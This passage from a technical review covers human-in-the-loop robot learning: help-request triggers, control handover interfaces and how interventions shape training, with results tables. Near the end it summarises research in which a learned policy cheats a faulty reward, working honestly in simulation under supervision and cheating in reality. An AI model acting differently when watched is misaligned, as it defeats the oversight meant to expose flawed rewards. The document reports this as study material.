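| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

Participants using ThriftyDAgger completed 80 per cent more robot tasks than those using the next-best methods and still found the most pairs. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger or constant watching. SafeDAgger did worse than constant watching on the robot task, so automatic requests can hinder more than they help if they come too often.

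### Requests from large pretrained policies

Many groups now start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Recent methods for requesting human help with VLAs use much the same signals as older methods, adapted to how VLAs produce actions.

Some VLAs output movements as a sequence of tokens, as a language model outputs text, and assign a probability to each possible token. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes a small additional network that tracks the uncertainty in these probabilities over time and predicts when the robot needs help to avoid a failure. Training it with the most detailed labels takes considerable human work, because an expert has to mark every time step of the robot's behaviour as "needs help" or "no help".

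Other VLAs use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a usable action. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, run a small ensemble and measure how far its members differ in the direction of each step. This applies the idea behind EnsembleDAgger while the action is still being generated. The measure detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. Using it to choose which demonstrations to collect raised average success on three real tasks from 39 to 47 per cent with the same number of demonstrations.

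A supervisor can sometimes respond to uncertain moments later. *VR-DAgger* (2026), which uses smaller policies, estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and comparing the outputs. It then extracts the uncertain parts of a run as short clips for a person to correct in virtual reality. A supervisor can handle these clips in a batch, but this does not help a robot that needs immediate intervention.

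*Assistron* (2026) takes a simpler approach, in which the policy moves the arm towards an object and a person handles the grasp or release. The system hands over control when it estimates that contact is likely and the policy is about to open or close the gripper. The person can also step in at any other time. This approach does not need the policy to detect its own mistakes, but it requires a person at every grasp, even the easy ones.

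Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, also use predicted disagreement, but add a way to choose the threshold λ. Their policy uses stored demonstrations, and a small network predicts the difference û between the policy's action and an expert's. The policy acts if û ≤ λ and requests help otherwise. To choose λ, the group sets the highest acceptable failure rate ε and tries several values of λ on a set of test tasks, with the expert responding to every request. For each value, they calculate the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were ε. A value passes if this probability is small enough, and the group uses the passing value that led to the fewest requests.

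This takes many attempts on a real robot. Suppose a group accepts a 10 per cent failure rate, tests ten candidates and wants at most a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing any of them. The test divides that 10 per cent chance among the candidates, so each has to pass at the 1 per cent level. Even a candidate that never fails needs 44 attempts, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just below 0.01, and ten such candidates need 440. The calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble the test tasks and that the policy's parameters stay fixed, so the result would soon be out of date in a loop that retrains the policy every few minutes.

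In simulated benchmarks with three VLAs, the method raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same approach without requests. Part of that gain comes from the expert, who takes over whenever the policy triggers a request. The method met its target in most but not all settings.

ThriftyDAgger's budget limits how often the robot asks the supervisor for help, regardless of how many failures result. Liu and colleagues' threshold limits failures instead, and lets the number of requests rise as far as necessary. A group with one busy supervisor and failures that cost little would probably want the budget, while a group handling expensive parts would probably want the threshold.

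### Asking only when help is likely to work

All the triggers so far are based on the assumption that a person's help will be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also estimate whether a person is likely to make a difference. Their robot explores unfamiliar terrain on its own, and a remote operator can place a waypoint on the map to guide it out of trouble. The task is navigation with a fixed driving system, so the results apply to robot arms that are learning only by analogy.

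The simplest rule tested triggers an alert if the robot has moved less than 0.04 metres for more than 12 seconds, or if the explored area has not grown for 10 seconds. The second condition catches a robot that keeps moving in circles.

The learned alert policy chooses between carrying on and sending an alert. Its inputs are the recent history of the robot's speed, position and progress, along with maps of nearby obstacles. The group trained it by reinforcement learning on recordings of 134 simulated missions. Each step earned +1 if the explored area grew and −1 if it did not. An alert followed by a useful intervention earned 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−ΔA)), where ΔA is the extra area explored afterwards, which gives a reward between 6 and 11. If nobody responded, the alert earned −1 if the robot got going again by itself and +1 if it stayed stuck. The group also trained the network to predict how much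 progress the robot would make alone and how much a person would help.

The group compared this policy with two others besides the fixed rule. One requested help when predicted progress without help was below 0.2 and the predicted benefit of help was above 0.2. The other, LinUCB, picks the option with the highest sum of estimated immediate reward and a bonus for uncertainty. The group ran the simulation 100 times, half with simulated experts and half with simulated novices, all modelled on 27 real operators. The simulated operators always responded immediately.

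| Simulated operator | Alert policy | Area explored (m²) | Recovery time (s) | Area per alert (m²) | Area gained within 10 s of an alert (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Fixed rule | 199.0 | 70.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Expert | Two predictions | 218.6 | 43.8 | 14.6 | 9.4 |
| Expert | LinUCB | 224.3 | 38.7 | 16.8 | 9.9 |
| Expert | Learned policy | 232.0 | 29.1 | 21.1 | 15.0 |
| Novice | Fixed rule | 189.7 | 100.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
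| Novice | Two predictions | 205.4 | 63.5 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| Novice | LinUCB | 205.8 | 56.7 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Novice | Learned policy | 217.0 | 41.2 | 16.7 | 12.0 |

Novices with the learned policy explored more than experts with the fixed rule, so in this simulation the timing of requests mattered more than the operator's skill. Compared with the fixed rule, the learned policy reduced the experts' lead over novices in recovery time from 30 to 12 seconds but increased their lead in explored area from 9 to 15 m².

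Much of the benefit came from the two extra predictions. When the group removed them and kept only the reinforcement learning, the explored area fell to 220.2 m² for experts and 198.6 m² for novices, both below LinUCB. The group also replayed 40 situations with and without human help to check whether the robot would have recovered on its own. Help added an average of 7.7 m² of explored area (95 per cent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

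In the physical study, 20 people supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. They explored an average of 569 m² without alerts, 596 m² with the fixed rule and 678 m² with the learned policy. The learned policy sent fewer alerts per session than the fixed rule (10.7 against 17.0), and a larger share of them led to an intervention and measurable progress (63 against 47 per cent). Scores on a standard workload questionnaire were 51.5 without alerts, 43.8 with the fixed rule and 39.5 with the learned policy.

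Recovery was about three seconds faster with the learned policy, but this difference was not statistically significant, nor were the differences in trust or in how useful people found the alerts. The participants were mostly novices, so the comparison between novices and experts comes only from the simulation. The physical study also left out LinUCB and the rule based on two predictions, so although it shows that the learned policy beats a simple stall detector in the field, it does not show that a group needs reinforcement learning to get most of the gain.

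### When no request comes

A robot-gated system is most likely to fail when the policy is wrong and its estimates don't show it. Suppose somebody nudges a wrist camera on the peg bench, so the hole appears three millimetres from its true position. The image still looks ordinary. The networks in an ensemble all learned from the same demonstrations, so they all steer to the same wrong place and their spread stays small. A network that predicts disagreement with the expert also receives a familiar-looking image. Römer and colleagues warn that large pretrained policies tend to act erratically but confidently in unfamiliar situations. They add that an unusual image is not a reliable sign of failure either, so lowering the novelty threshold may just cause more false alarms.

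In the ring experiment, Hoque and colleagues ran each trained policy 20 times with a person available to help. HG-DAgger, in which the person watched throughout, succeeded all 20 times, as did ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger succeeded 17 times and LazyDAgger 11. In LazyDAgger's nine failures, a capable person was available, but the robot either did not ask for help or did not get enough. ThriftyDAgger without its novelty trigger succeeded 12 times, which suggests that the critic's risk estimate is not enough by itself.

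A budget does not prevent such misses. ThriftyDAgger's thresholds pick out roughly the most suspicious 1 per cent of states on each measure, however many states need help. A small budget therefore guarantees misses early in training, when the policy is often wrong.

Rules that measure the robot's progress do not depend on the policy's confidence. With the nudged camera, the peg would soon catch on the rim and stop, which would trigger a rule like CSIRO's. The 12-second window would have to be shorter, because an attempt on the bench lasts five seconds. An alert after one second with less than a millimetre of movement might be a reasonable starting point. Such a rule would still not trigger if the peg moved smoothly towards a cable, because the robot would appear to be making progress.

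A human watcher could catch both problems if they were looking. In the user study with three robots, people who had to monitor everything themselves completed 5.1 tasks, compared with 9.2 when ThriftyDAgger called them. CSIRO's participants said they struggled to divide their attention between the robot and the labels, and that alerts were most useful when they were busy with the labels.

A camera filming the supervisor's face could let software detect robot errors without the supervisor pressing anything. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) filmed 23 people as a robot arm dropped a box. Their faces changed after half a second on average, but two people showed no visible reaction. The software took about 3.25 seconds to detect the error and raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. That delay is too long for a five-second attempt,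 and the method still works only if someone is watching.

A system can also let either the software or the human supervisor start an intervention, as in Confidence-Based Autonomy, an older method described by Kelly and colleagues. If the software missed 10 per cent of problems and the supervisor independently missed 20 per cent, together they would miss 2 per cent. In practice their misses are probably not independent, because a person who gets used to being called by the software may watch less closely.

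### Choosing for a particular task

The first consideration is how fast harm can occur, since neither a watching supervisor nor a robot that requests help can prevent harm that is too fast for a person to react to. The next is whether the robot can wait safely for the supervisor to return from other work, as LazyDAgger assumes. A gripper holding a peg above the board can wait, but an arm carrying a slippery bottle may not be able to, so someone should be watching with a hand on the control. A task with irreversible steps needs either a watcher or a request before each of those steps.

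For slower problems, the choice depends on what a miss costs and how often the robot needs help. Robot-gating saves the supervisor time if

T − r(2L + D) > m·c.

T is the time a supervisor would spend watching one attempt, r is the number of requests per attempt, L is the time each switch of control takes, and D is the time spent steering per request. On the right, m is the number of extra misses per attempt compared with a human watcher, and c is the supervisor time each miss takes up.

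If a one-minute task has one request every two attempts, and each request takes 6 seconds of steering plus 5 seconds to switch to the robot and 5 to switch back, the supervisor spends an average of 8 seconds per attempt. That saves 52 seconds compared with watching the whole attempt. If the software misses one problem in 100 attempts that a watcher would have caught, robot-gating saves time overall as long as a miss loses less than about 87 minutes. A dropped plastic part is well below that limit, but a broken gripper that takes a day to replace far exceeds it. Possible injuries do not belong in this calculation.

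Watching takes less time than answering requests when the robot needs help often. If the robot in this example needed help four times per attempt, requests would take 64 seconds, compared with 60 seconds for watching the whole attempt. It therefore makes sense to begin training with a watcher and switch to requests as the policy improves, after using records of the watched attempts to check how many problems the trigger would have missed.

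The peg bench should stay human-gated for now. Each attempt lasts five seconds and the supervisor has to reset the board afterward, so having the robot request help would free the supervisor for only a few seconds at a time, too short to do other work. A stall alert would still be useful when the supervisor looks away, and it would be easy to add.

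## How control passes to the human and back

When an intervention begins, control of the arm switches from the policy to a person, and the switch can disturb the task. A jolt at takeover may knock over the object the supervisor meant to save, and the recording will then include the jolt as part of the correction.

### The first half-second

If the operator's device specifies an absolute position, the arm's target jumps at takeover from the policy's position to the device's, however far apart they are. Suppose the supervisor at the peg bench steers with a leader arm, a small copy of the robot whose joint angles the robot imitates, and it is resting in a pose that corresponds to a point 6 cm left of the peg. The software limits each command to 2 cm, so the robot moves the peg to that point in three commands. The jump takes 0.3 s, less than half the supervisor's reaction time. If the gripper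 is 60 cm from the shoulder, a 6-degree mismatch at the shoulder joint is enough to cause it.

If something blocks the peg, the same 6 cm gap makes the robot push with 60 newtons at the stiffness used earlier, unless the controller limits the gap.

Matching the positions does not preserve the force the arm is applying. When an arm presses on something, its target position is slightly inside the surface. If the software resets the target to the arm's actual position at takeover, the force disappears at once. That is harmless if a peg is stuck on a rim, but a book the robot has half raised would fall. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, point out that any takeover interrupts the force unless the person instantly reproduces it. They add that people using a SpaceMouse or joystick need a short time to adjust before their corrections become accurate.

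Many policies also plan several commands ahead. The software has to discard the unused ones at takeover, or the arm may carry them out after the person has begun to steer.

### Commands relative to the robot's position

The simplest remedy is a device that sends changes in position instead of absolute positions. On a SpaceMouse, the direction and distance the person pushes the puck set the gripper's direction and speed, and springs return the puck to its centre when the person lets go. An untouched puck commands no movement, so the person can take over without first matching the device's pose to the robot's.

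A hand-held virtual-reality controller does have a pose of its own. The software can store that pose and the robot's at the moment of takeover, t₀, and afterwards add only the hand's movement:

x_target(t) = x_robot(t₀) + [x_hand(t) − x_hand(t₀)].

The term in brackets is zero at t₀, so the arm stays where it is. The headset system described earlier, which Jiang and colleagues call PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), aligns its controller this way each time the operator presses the trigger.

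The drawback is that an operator whose arm is fully stretched has to let go, draw the hand back and take hold again. In PHIL, letting go returns control to the policy immediately, so the policy would drive the robot during the pause. A separate "hold still" button would prevent this. A SpaceMouse doesn't need one for this purpose because its puck barely moves.

### A leader arm that follows the robot

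Another remedy is to keep the operator's device aligned with the robot all the time. In *HACTS*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a leader arm whose seven small motors make it copy the robot's joint positions while the policy is running. They compare it to the steering wheel of a self-driving car, which should already match the direction of the wheels when the driver takes over. A foot pedal switches control between the policy and the person. The parts cost $247, and the system needs only joint positions from the robot, which most arms report.

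The group tested HACTS by training policies to open a box, put a steamed bun in a steamer and turn a mug upright. They trained a first policy on 50 demonstrations, then added either 50 more demonstrations or 50 runs with human interventions. In situations where the first policy tended to fail, the policies trained with interventions succeeded in 5, 8 and 7 of ten attempts on the three tasks, compared with 4, 6 and 4 for those trained with extra demonstrations. People could evidently make useful corrections with the device. But the comparison varied only the training data, not the leader arm, so it does not measure how much mirroring reduces jumps, dropped objects or the operator's effort.

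Mirroring can also leave mismatches in position and force at takeover. A leader arm that lags 0.05 s behind a robot moving at 0.2 m/s is 1 cm out of position, although the software can cancel this offset with the formula above. Because HACTS copies positions but not forces, a compliant robot that was pressing on something may lose that force when the person takes over.

### Fingers and the "gesture jump"

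The mismatch is harder to avoid with robot hands. A motor can move a leader arm into place, but an ordinary glove cannot bend the operator's fingers. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, switching directly to the glove commands the robot to open its hand. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a gesture jump and study it on a robot with two arms and two 21-joint hands.

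The method records the positions of the operator's and the robot's hands at takeover. At every control step, it then searches for robot joint angles that move the robot's fingertips as far from their starting positions as the operator's have moved. Other terms in the calculation close the robot's thumb and finger when the operator pinches, keep parts of the hand from colliding and discourage abrupt changes. For the arms, the software adds a small movement to the policy's command, based on the operator's recent wrist movement. This added movement fades when the wrist stops. The operator can take over completely or leave the policy in charge and adjust its commands.

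To measure the jump, an operator secured a grasp by teleoperation, let the policy run, then switched to human control three times in each of ten trials. The jump was the change in the hand's joint commands from one control step to the next. When the robot held a bread clip, direct switching caused an average jump of 0.0438. Applying the simple relative formula to the finger joints reduced this to 0.00623, and the new method reduced it to 0.000068. The paper's advertised reduction of 99.8 per cent is therefore correct for this task, but the simple formula alone achieves 86 per cent. With the drill, the new method reduced the jump by 99 per cent, from 0.0275 to 0.000265. Direct switching often made the hand drop the tool or loosen its hold on the trigger, while the new method kept the grasp in nearly every trial.

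A second test examined how well people could work once they had control. Each of two operators did five trials per method and task, starting each trial in control. An operator who ran out of room could disengage and start another intervention.

| Method | Time to place parts (s) | Grasp retries, 10 trials | Interventions, 10 trials | Drill trigger pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct switching to the glove | 52.9 | 8 | 21 | 10 of 10 |
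| Simple relative formula | 56.7 | 9 | 23 | 8 of 10 |
| Steps calculated from fingertip movement | 68.0 | 14 | 31 | 7 of 10 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 42.8 | 1 | 17 | 8 of 10 |

The simple formula removed most of the jump but left people slightly slower than with direct switching, because errors built up during fast movements and the fingers ended in awkward positions. A smooth takeover is therefore not enough if the device is hard to steer afterwards. With the new method, retries fell from eight to one, a large drop, but each method had only ten trials. Direct switching was still the most reliable way to press the drill's trigger. The group attributes this to their method's slightly different finger mapping and the lack of touch feedback. Completion times and interventions are only rough measures of effort, and the trials did not include a workload questionnaire.

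### Pushing on a robot that keeps going

In CR-DAgger, the system from *Compliant Residual DAgger*, the policy keeps controlling the arm while the person corrects it. The person holds a handle near the robot's tool and pushes the arm off its path. A compliant controller with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre lets the arm yield, so a push of 20 newtons shifts it by about 2 cm. The person feels through the handle which way the policy is driving the arm. A force sensor measures contact, and a key on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends.

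Xu and colleagues compared this with a full takeover on the same hardware, in which the software cleared the waiting commands and set the stiffness to zero. They collected 50 correction episodes with each method on a task that involved tipping books upright on a shelf, and tested each resulting policy 20 times. The policy trained on pushes had a 45 per cent higher success rate than the one trained on takeovers. The takeover policy sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as pulling its fingers back too early. This suggests that the takeovers left disturbances in the data, but the experiment did not measure the jump in force. It also did not measure effort, and the group acknowledges that holding the handle may be more work than teleoperation.

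The person must push harder to make larger corrections. Holding the arm 5 cm off its path takes about 50 newtons, the weight of 5 kg, so the handle suits small adjustments and cannot replace a stop button. The group recommends starting these corrections only once the policy succeeds at least 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Because the person's hand stays on the moving robot throughout, the whole bench needs the force limits and risk assessment of a collaborative application.

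### Seeing the movement before it happens

PHIL shows the operator a preview of the gripper's path, so the operator can take over while the arm is still in free space, before it jams or loses its grip. The preview keeps updating while the operator steers, showing what the policy would do if it regained control.

Jiang and colleagues did not record how many seconds earlier people stepped in with the preview, but they did count unnecessary recoveries by the trained policies, such as backing away and trying again when nothing had gone wrong. In 120 successful attempts, policies trained on ordinary corrections made 214 unnecessary recoveries, compared with 21 for policies trained on corrections made with the preview. Both sets of policies were trained with HG-DAgger, so the difference probably comes from the corrections. A person who intervenes after an error has to demonstrate backing out of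 it, and the policy may then copy this when it doesn't need to.

The preview's effect on task success was less consistent. With the training method held fixed, the preview raised success from 20 to 36 per cent on putting a lemon in a drawer, but lowered it from 48 to 40 per cent on folding a towel. Each condition had 25 attempts, so the drop on towel folding was a difference of two attempts.

Jiang and colleagues expect the preview to reduce the mental work of anticipating the robot, but the trials did not measure workload. The closest measure is the share of training data that came from human corrections, which averaged 19.6 per cent without the preview and 18.5 per cent with it across the 12 combinations of task and number of demonstrations. People therefore steered for about as long in both cases. The preview might still make watching less tiring, or wearing a headset and checking a new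 path every half-second might make it more tiring.

### Delay between the operator and the robot

Remote operation brings back the mismatch that these interfaces remove. Suppose video takes 0.2 s to reach the operator and commands take 0.1 s to reach the robot. A mirrored leader arm then shows where the robot was 0.2 s ago, and by the time the arm's first command arrives, that position is 0.3 s old. If the robot is moving at 0.2 m/s, the command would pull it back 6 cm. To avoid this, the computer next to the robot should record the starting position when the takeover signal arrives, and the operator's device should send only changes in position from then on.

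The same delay makes precise steering slow. If the operator moves the peg at 5 cm/s and lets go when the picture shows it above the hole, the peg overshoots by 1.5 cm, even without counting the operator's reaction time. To keep the overshoot to 1 mm, the operator would have to move it at about 3 mm/s. The operator may do better with short movements, waiting for the picture to catch up after each one. Sending forces back to the operator's hand is also difficult, because a delayed force may no longer match the contact and can make the device and the robot oscillate.

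In systems where the operator returns control to the policy by letting go, the robot's computer may treat a lost connection as a release and restart the policy in the middle of a correction. The operator's computer should therefore send a regular signal throughout the intervention. If that signal stops without an explicit release, the robot should stop and hold its position, provided it can do so safely.

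### Handing control back

In most of these systems, the person alone decides when to return control, by letting go, pressing a key or using a pedal. Letting go is quick but can happen by accident. A separate keypress prevents accidental releases, though a supervisor may forget it and leave the arm idle until the attempt times out. In LazyDAgger, software returns control once the policy's proposed actions are close enough to the human's.

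Handing control back is safer when the person requests it and the software checks the request. On the peg bench, the software could require that the gripper is nearly still, the contact force is low, and the policy's next command points in roughly the same direction as the person's last few. If a check fails, the arm stays under human control and a light shows the supervisor which check failed. These checks can't guarantee that the policy will succeed, so the supervisor still has to choose a good moment.

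A good time to hand control back to the policy is when it usually succeeds from the current state and a second's hesitation would do no harm, such as when a straight peg is 2 cm above the hole. States that don't meet these conditions include a slipping bottle, an arm within reach of someone's fingers, and a peg pressing on the rim, where the policy's first target may suddenly raise the force.

Handing control back can also make the robot jump. PHIL resumes immediately on release, using a plan that may be up to half a second old. If the person has moved the gripper since the plan was made, the plan's next absolute position may be some distance from where the gripper is now. In CR-DAgger, the arm may spring back towards the policy's path if the person lets go of the handle suddenly, because the policy makes a new plan only once a second. Letting go gradually gives the policy time to plan from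 the new position.

Releasing too early often leads to a second intervention. Suppose the supervisor lifts the peg off the rim and lets go while it is still 3 mm off centre. The policy has changed little, if at all, in those few seconds, so it is likely to bring the peg down on the rim again. The supervisor then has to notice the problem, take over and correct it a second time. Releasing s seconds earlier saves time only if

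p(2L + D) < s,

where p is the added chance of a second intervention, and L and D are again the switching and steering times. If a switch takes 3 s and the second correction 1 s, releasing one second earlier pays off only if it adds less than a 14 per cent chance of another intervention. For a supervisor whose hand is already on the SpaceMouse, with switches of 0.7 s, the limit is about 42 per cent. But a second jam may also use up the rest of a five-second attempt. In PHIL an early release can spoil the data too, because the corrective example may include the policy's own movements just after the release.

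### Choosing an interface for the peg bench

A SpaceMouse is the sensible first choice for this bench. It has no pose to align, it can tilt the peg as well as move it, and the supervisor's hand stays outside the box. A HACTS-style leader arm would be worth trying if the SpaceMouse proved too awkward for freeing jammed pegs. The bench has a simple gripper, so it doesn't need gloves, and a headset preview would have to line up with the real board to within a millimetre or so to show whether the peg will miss the hole. Whichever device the group chooses, it should check the following before training starts:

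- With the arm moving slowly in free air, take over 20 times without steering. The gripper should come to rest without jumping sideways or backwards.
- Repeat this with the peg pressing lightly on the rim, and record the force. It should not rise at takeover or at hand-back.
- Confirm that the software discards the policy's remaining commands at takeover.
- Free a jammed peg ten times, noting how long each correction takes and whether the operator runs out of room.
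- Check that the supervisor can reach the stop button without letting go of the device.
- Let go by accident on purpose, then unplug the device during a correction. The unplugged device should stop the arm, and the accidental release should not restart the policy while the peg is jammed.
- For remote operation, measure the full delay from a movement of the operator's hand to its appearance on the screen, and set the steering speed accordingly.
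- During the first hour of training, count the interventions that begin within two seconds of a hand-back. If there are more than a few, have the supervisor hold on until the peg is centred above the hole.

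## What the robot learns from being interrupted

Even a smooth takeover can teach the robot the wrong lesson, depending on which action the software records at that moment and how the critic uses the record.

### When a rescue makes a risky route look good

Suppose the robot at the peg bench has two ways to get the peg into the hole. On the safe route, it lifts the peg, centres it and lowers it, which takes five steps. On the risky route, it drags the peg straight at the hole, and after one step the peg catches on the rim. The policy then pushes, jams the peg and fails, unless the supervisor takes over at the rim and lifts the peg clear. With that help, the peg is in the hole two steps later, after three steps in total.

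The reward for success is 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each step to keep the numbers simple. The safe route is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The risky route is worth 0.9³ = 0.73 with a rescue and 0 without one. A robot that will eventually work alone should therefore take the safe route.

If the software logs the action the robot proposed, the record shows the robot pushing at the rim and succeeding two steps later, so the critic learns that pushing there has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. The risky start leads to the rim, so its value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. This is higher than 0.59, so training favours the risky route. Once the supervisor leaves, the policy drags the peg to the rim, pushes and fails.

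If the software logs the human's action, the critic learns that lifting is worth 0.81, while pushing keeps its value of 0 from earlier attempts without a rescue. The value of the risky start then depends on what the policy would do at the rim. If it would still push, the risky start is worth 0 and the safe route has the higher value. If it has learned to lift, the risky start is worth 0.73, which is correct because the robot can now complete the shorter route alone.

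| Action logged at the rim | Next action the critic assumes | Value of risky start | Preferred route | Result without the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's push | Push | 0.73 | Risky | Failure |
| Human's lift | Policy's own action, still a push | 0 | Safe | Success in five steps |
| Human's lift | Policy's own action, now a lift | 0.73 | Risky | Success in three steps |
| Human's lift | Human's lift, which the policy has not learned | 0.73 | Risky | Failure |

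Logging the proposed action does more harm when the supervisor is reliable. If the supervisor rescues a share p of the risky attempts, the risky start appears to be worth 0.73p, which exceeds 0.59 when p is above 0.81. The robot would therefore learn to take the risk from a supervisor who rescues nine in ten attempts, but not from one who rescues seven in ten.

Logging the executed action also has a weakness. The critic's value of 0 for pushing comes only from attempts that failed without a rescue. If the supervisor always steps in before the robot pushes at the rim, the data contain no such pushes, and the critic may greatly overestimate their value.

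### How different algorithms respond to overrides

The last row of the table shows that the right log is not enough if the critic assumes that help will keep coming. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) identifies which common algorithms make this assumption.

Q-learning, a standard method, moves its estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, regardless of which action followed. Langlois and Everitt prove that, if the log holds executed actions, Q-learning ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the best one. In what they call virtual Sarsa, the software draws that action from the policy, and the final policy is the same as with Q-learning. In empirical Sarsa, it uses the executed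 action, so the estimates include the effects of future overrides, as in the last row of the table. Methods that only compare the total reward of whole policies, such as evolution strategies, adapt to every override.

In one test, the learner chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. The reward for honest work was 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, but the reward was faulty, so cheating received 1 more in both settings. If the learner chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real attempt and the learner received a reward of −3.

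Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The Q-learning and virtual Sarsa policies chose reality and tried to cheat, but the supervisor kept stopping them. The empirical Sarsa policy cheated in simulation, where no supervisor intervened. Evolution strategies found a policy that worked honestly in simulation and cheated in reality, which earned the full reward of 3. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring policies arguably the best, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

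Logging the action the robot chose before the override changes what it learns, because the override then looks like part of the environment. In another test, a simulated agent could drink whisky that made its later movements partly random. Q-learning on executed actions produced a policy that drank it, and Langlois and Everitt point out that logging the intended actions would have taught the agent not to drink. The same distinction applies on a training bench. A worn joint that distorts commands will still be there after training, so the log should record the intended command and let the robot learn to allow for the distortion. But the supervisor will be gone by then, so during a correction the log should record the human's command.

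Several of the robot-learning methods below resemble virtual Sarsa because they draw the critic's next action from the policy. The proofs for virtual Sarsa do not fully apply to these methods, because the proofs assume a simple table of values and unlimited tries of every action in every situation, and a supervisor deliberately prevents some of those tries.

### Copying corrections with extra weight

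The simplest way to use an intervention is to imitate it, as HG-DAgger does. Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also imitates the robot's own actions but gives each recorded step a weight. Training maximises the average of

w(c) log π(a | s), with w(c) = P*(c)/P(c),

where c is the type of step, P(c) is that type's share of the data and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Corrections receive half of the total. The 15 robot actions before each correction receive nothing, because the operator took about two seconds to react and those actions probably include the mistake. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions get what is left.

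If the data are 20 per cent demonstrations, 10 per cent corrections, 10 per cent steps just before corrections and 60 per cent other robot actions, the weights are 1, 5, 0 and 0.5 respectively. In the rescue example, training would include the lift and leave out the drag towards the rim. However, the length of the window dropped before each correction has to suit the task. On the peg bench, two seconds is two-fifths of an attempt, so dropping that much could remove a good approach along with the error.

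The paper reports that after three rounds of deployment and retraining, policies working alone did 8 per cent better in simulation and 27 per cent better on real hardware than policies trained with the best earlier method. The hardware figures come from one training run per method and 32 trials of its best checkpoint, with a single operator per task. On two simulated tasks, giving corrections more or less than half the weight made the policy worse.

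Attempts with many interventions were also the most useful to keep. When the group stored only 500 attempts and discarded those with the fewest interventions first, the results matched or beat those from keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast.

The group also tried reinforcement learning on the same data, with rewards of 1 for success, 0.25 for corrections and −0.25 for the steps just before them. It did worse than weighted imitation. The human had made sure that every attempt ended in success, so the data contained many mistakes that the human corrected but no failures. The paper suggests that this is why the critic learned poorly.

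### Adding corrections to the replay data

HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues) trains its critic on failures as well as human corrections. It stores everything that happens during training in one buffer, and the demonstrations plus a second copy of every correction in another. Each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer. The critic's update uses the standard target, r + γQ(s′, a′), with no special reward for corrections, so they gain influence only because training uses them more often.

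The extra influence can be large. Suppose a run has produced 10,000 steps, including 1,000 correction steps, and the second store holds those corrections plus 1,000 demonstration steps. If each batch draws 128 steps from each store, a given robot step has about a 1.3 per cent chance of appearing in it. A given correction step has about a 7.7 per cent chance, six times as high, because it is in both stores.

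Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, ran HIL-SERL on eight real tasks with these batch sizes, 20 demonstrations per task and 40 to 65 minutes of training. The robot received a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 0.05 for every other step. HIL-SERL reached about 90 per cent success at opening a cabinet after roughly 35 minutes of training. In 15 final trials per task, it succeeded 93 per cent of the time at closing a bin, 47 per cent at picking up a spoon, 27 per cent at pushing a T-shaped block and never at hanging a decorative knot on a hook.

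These conditions were harder than HIL-SERL's usual ones. Objects could move up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the gripper could rotate freely, so the robot had much more to explore. In separate trials by Teegavarapu and colleagues, four people supervised simulated arms on two tasks, and HIL-SERL learned neither task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. It also needed substantially more human intervention than their own method. Both groups were comparing HIL-SERL with methods they had developed themselves. HIL-SERL would probably do better on the peg bench, which has a small box and requires a single skill.

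### Trusting inconsistent corrections less

HIL-SERL treats a confident correction and a fumbled one alike. SiLRI, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, varies the amount of imitation with how consistently people act in each situation. It trains the policy to minimise

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s)),

where π(s) is the policy's action and β(s) is the average human action that a separate network predicts for situation s. The weight λ(s) comes from another network. It rises when the squared distance between the two actions exceeds 6σ(s) + 0.1, where σ(s) is the spread of human actions, and falls when the distance is smaller. The policy therefore stays close to the human where people do much the same thing each time, and follows the critic where they do not.

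On the knot task, people picked up the knot consistently but varied widely when hanging it on the small hook. SiLRI reached 100 per cent success on this task after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40 per cent as poor corrections accumulated. SiLRI also reached 90 per cent success in at most half the time HIL-SERL took. The changing weight seems to matter, since a fixed λ of 0.5 gave an equally fast start on the bin task but performance later fell. Removing imitation delayed learning by about 13 minutes.

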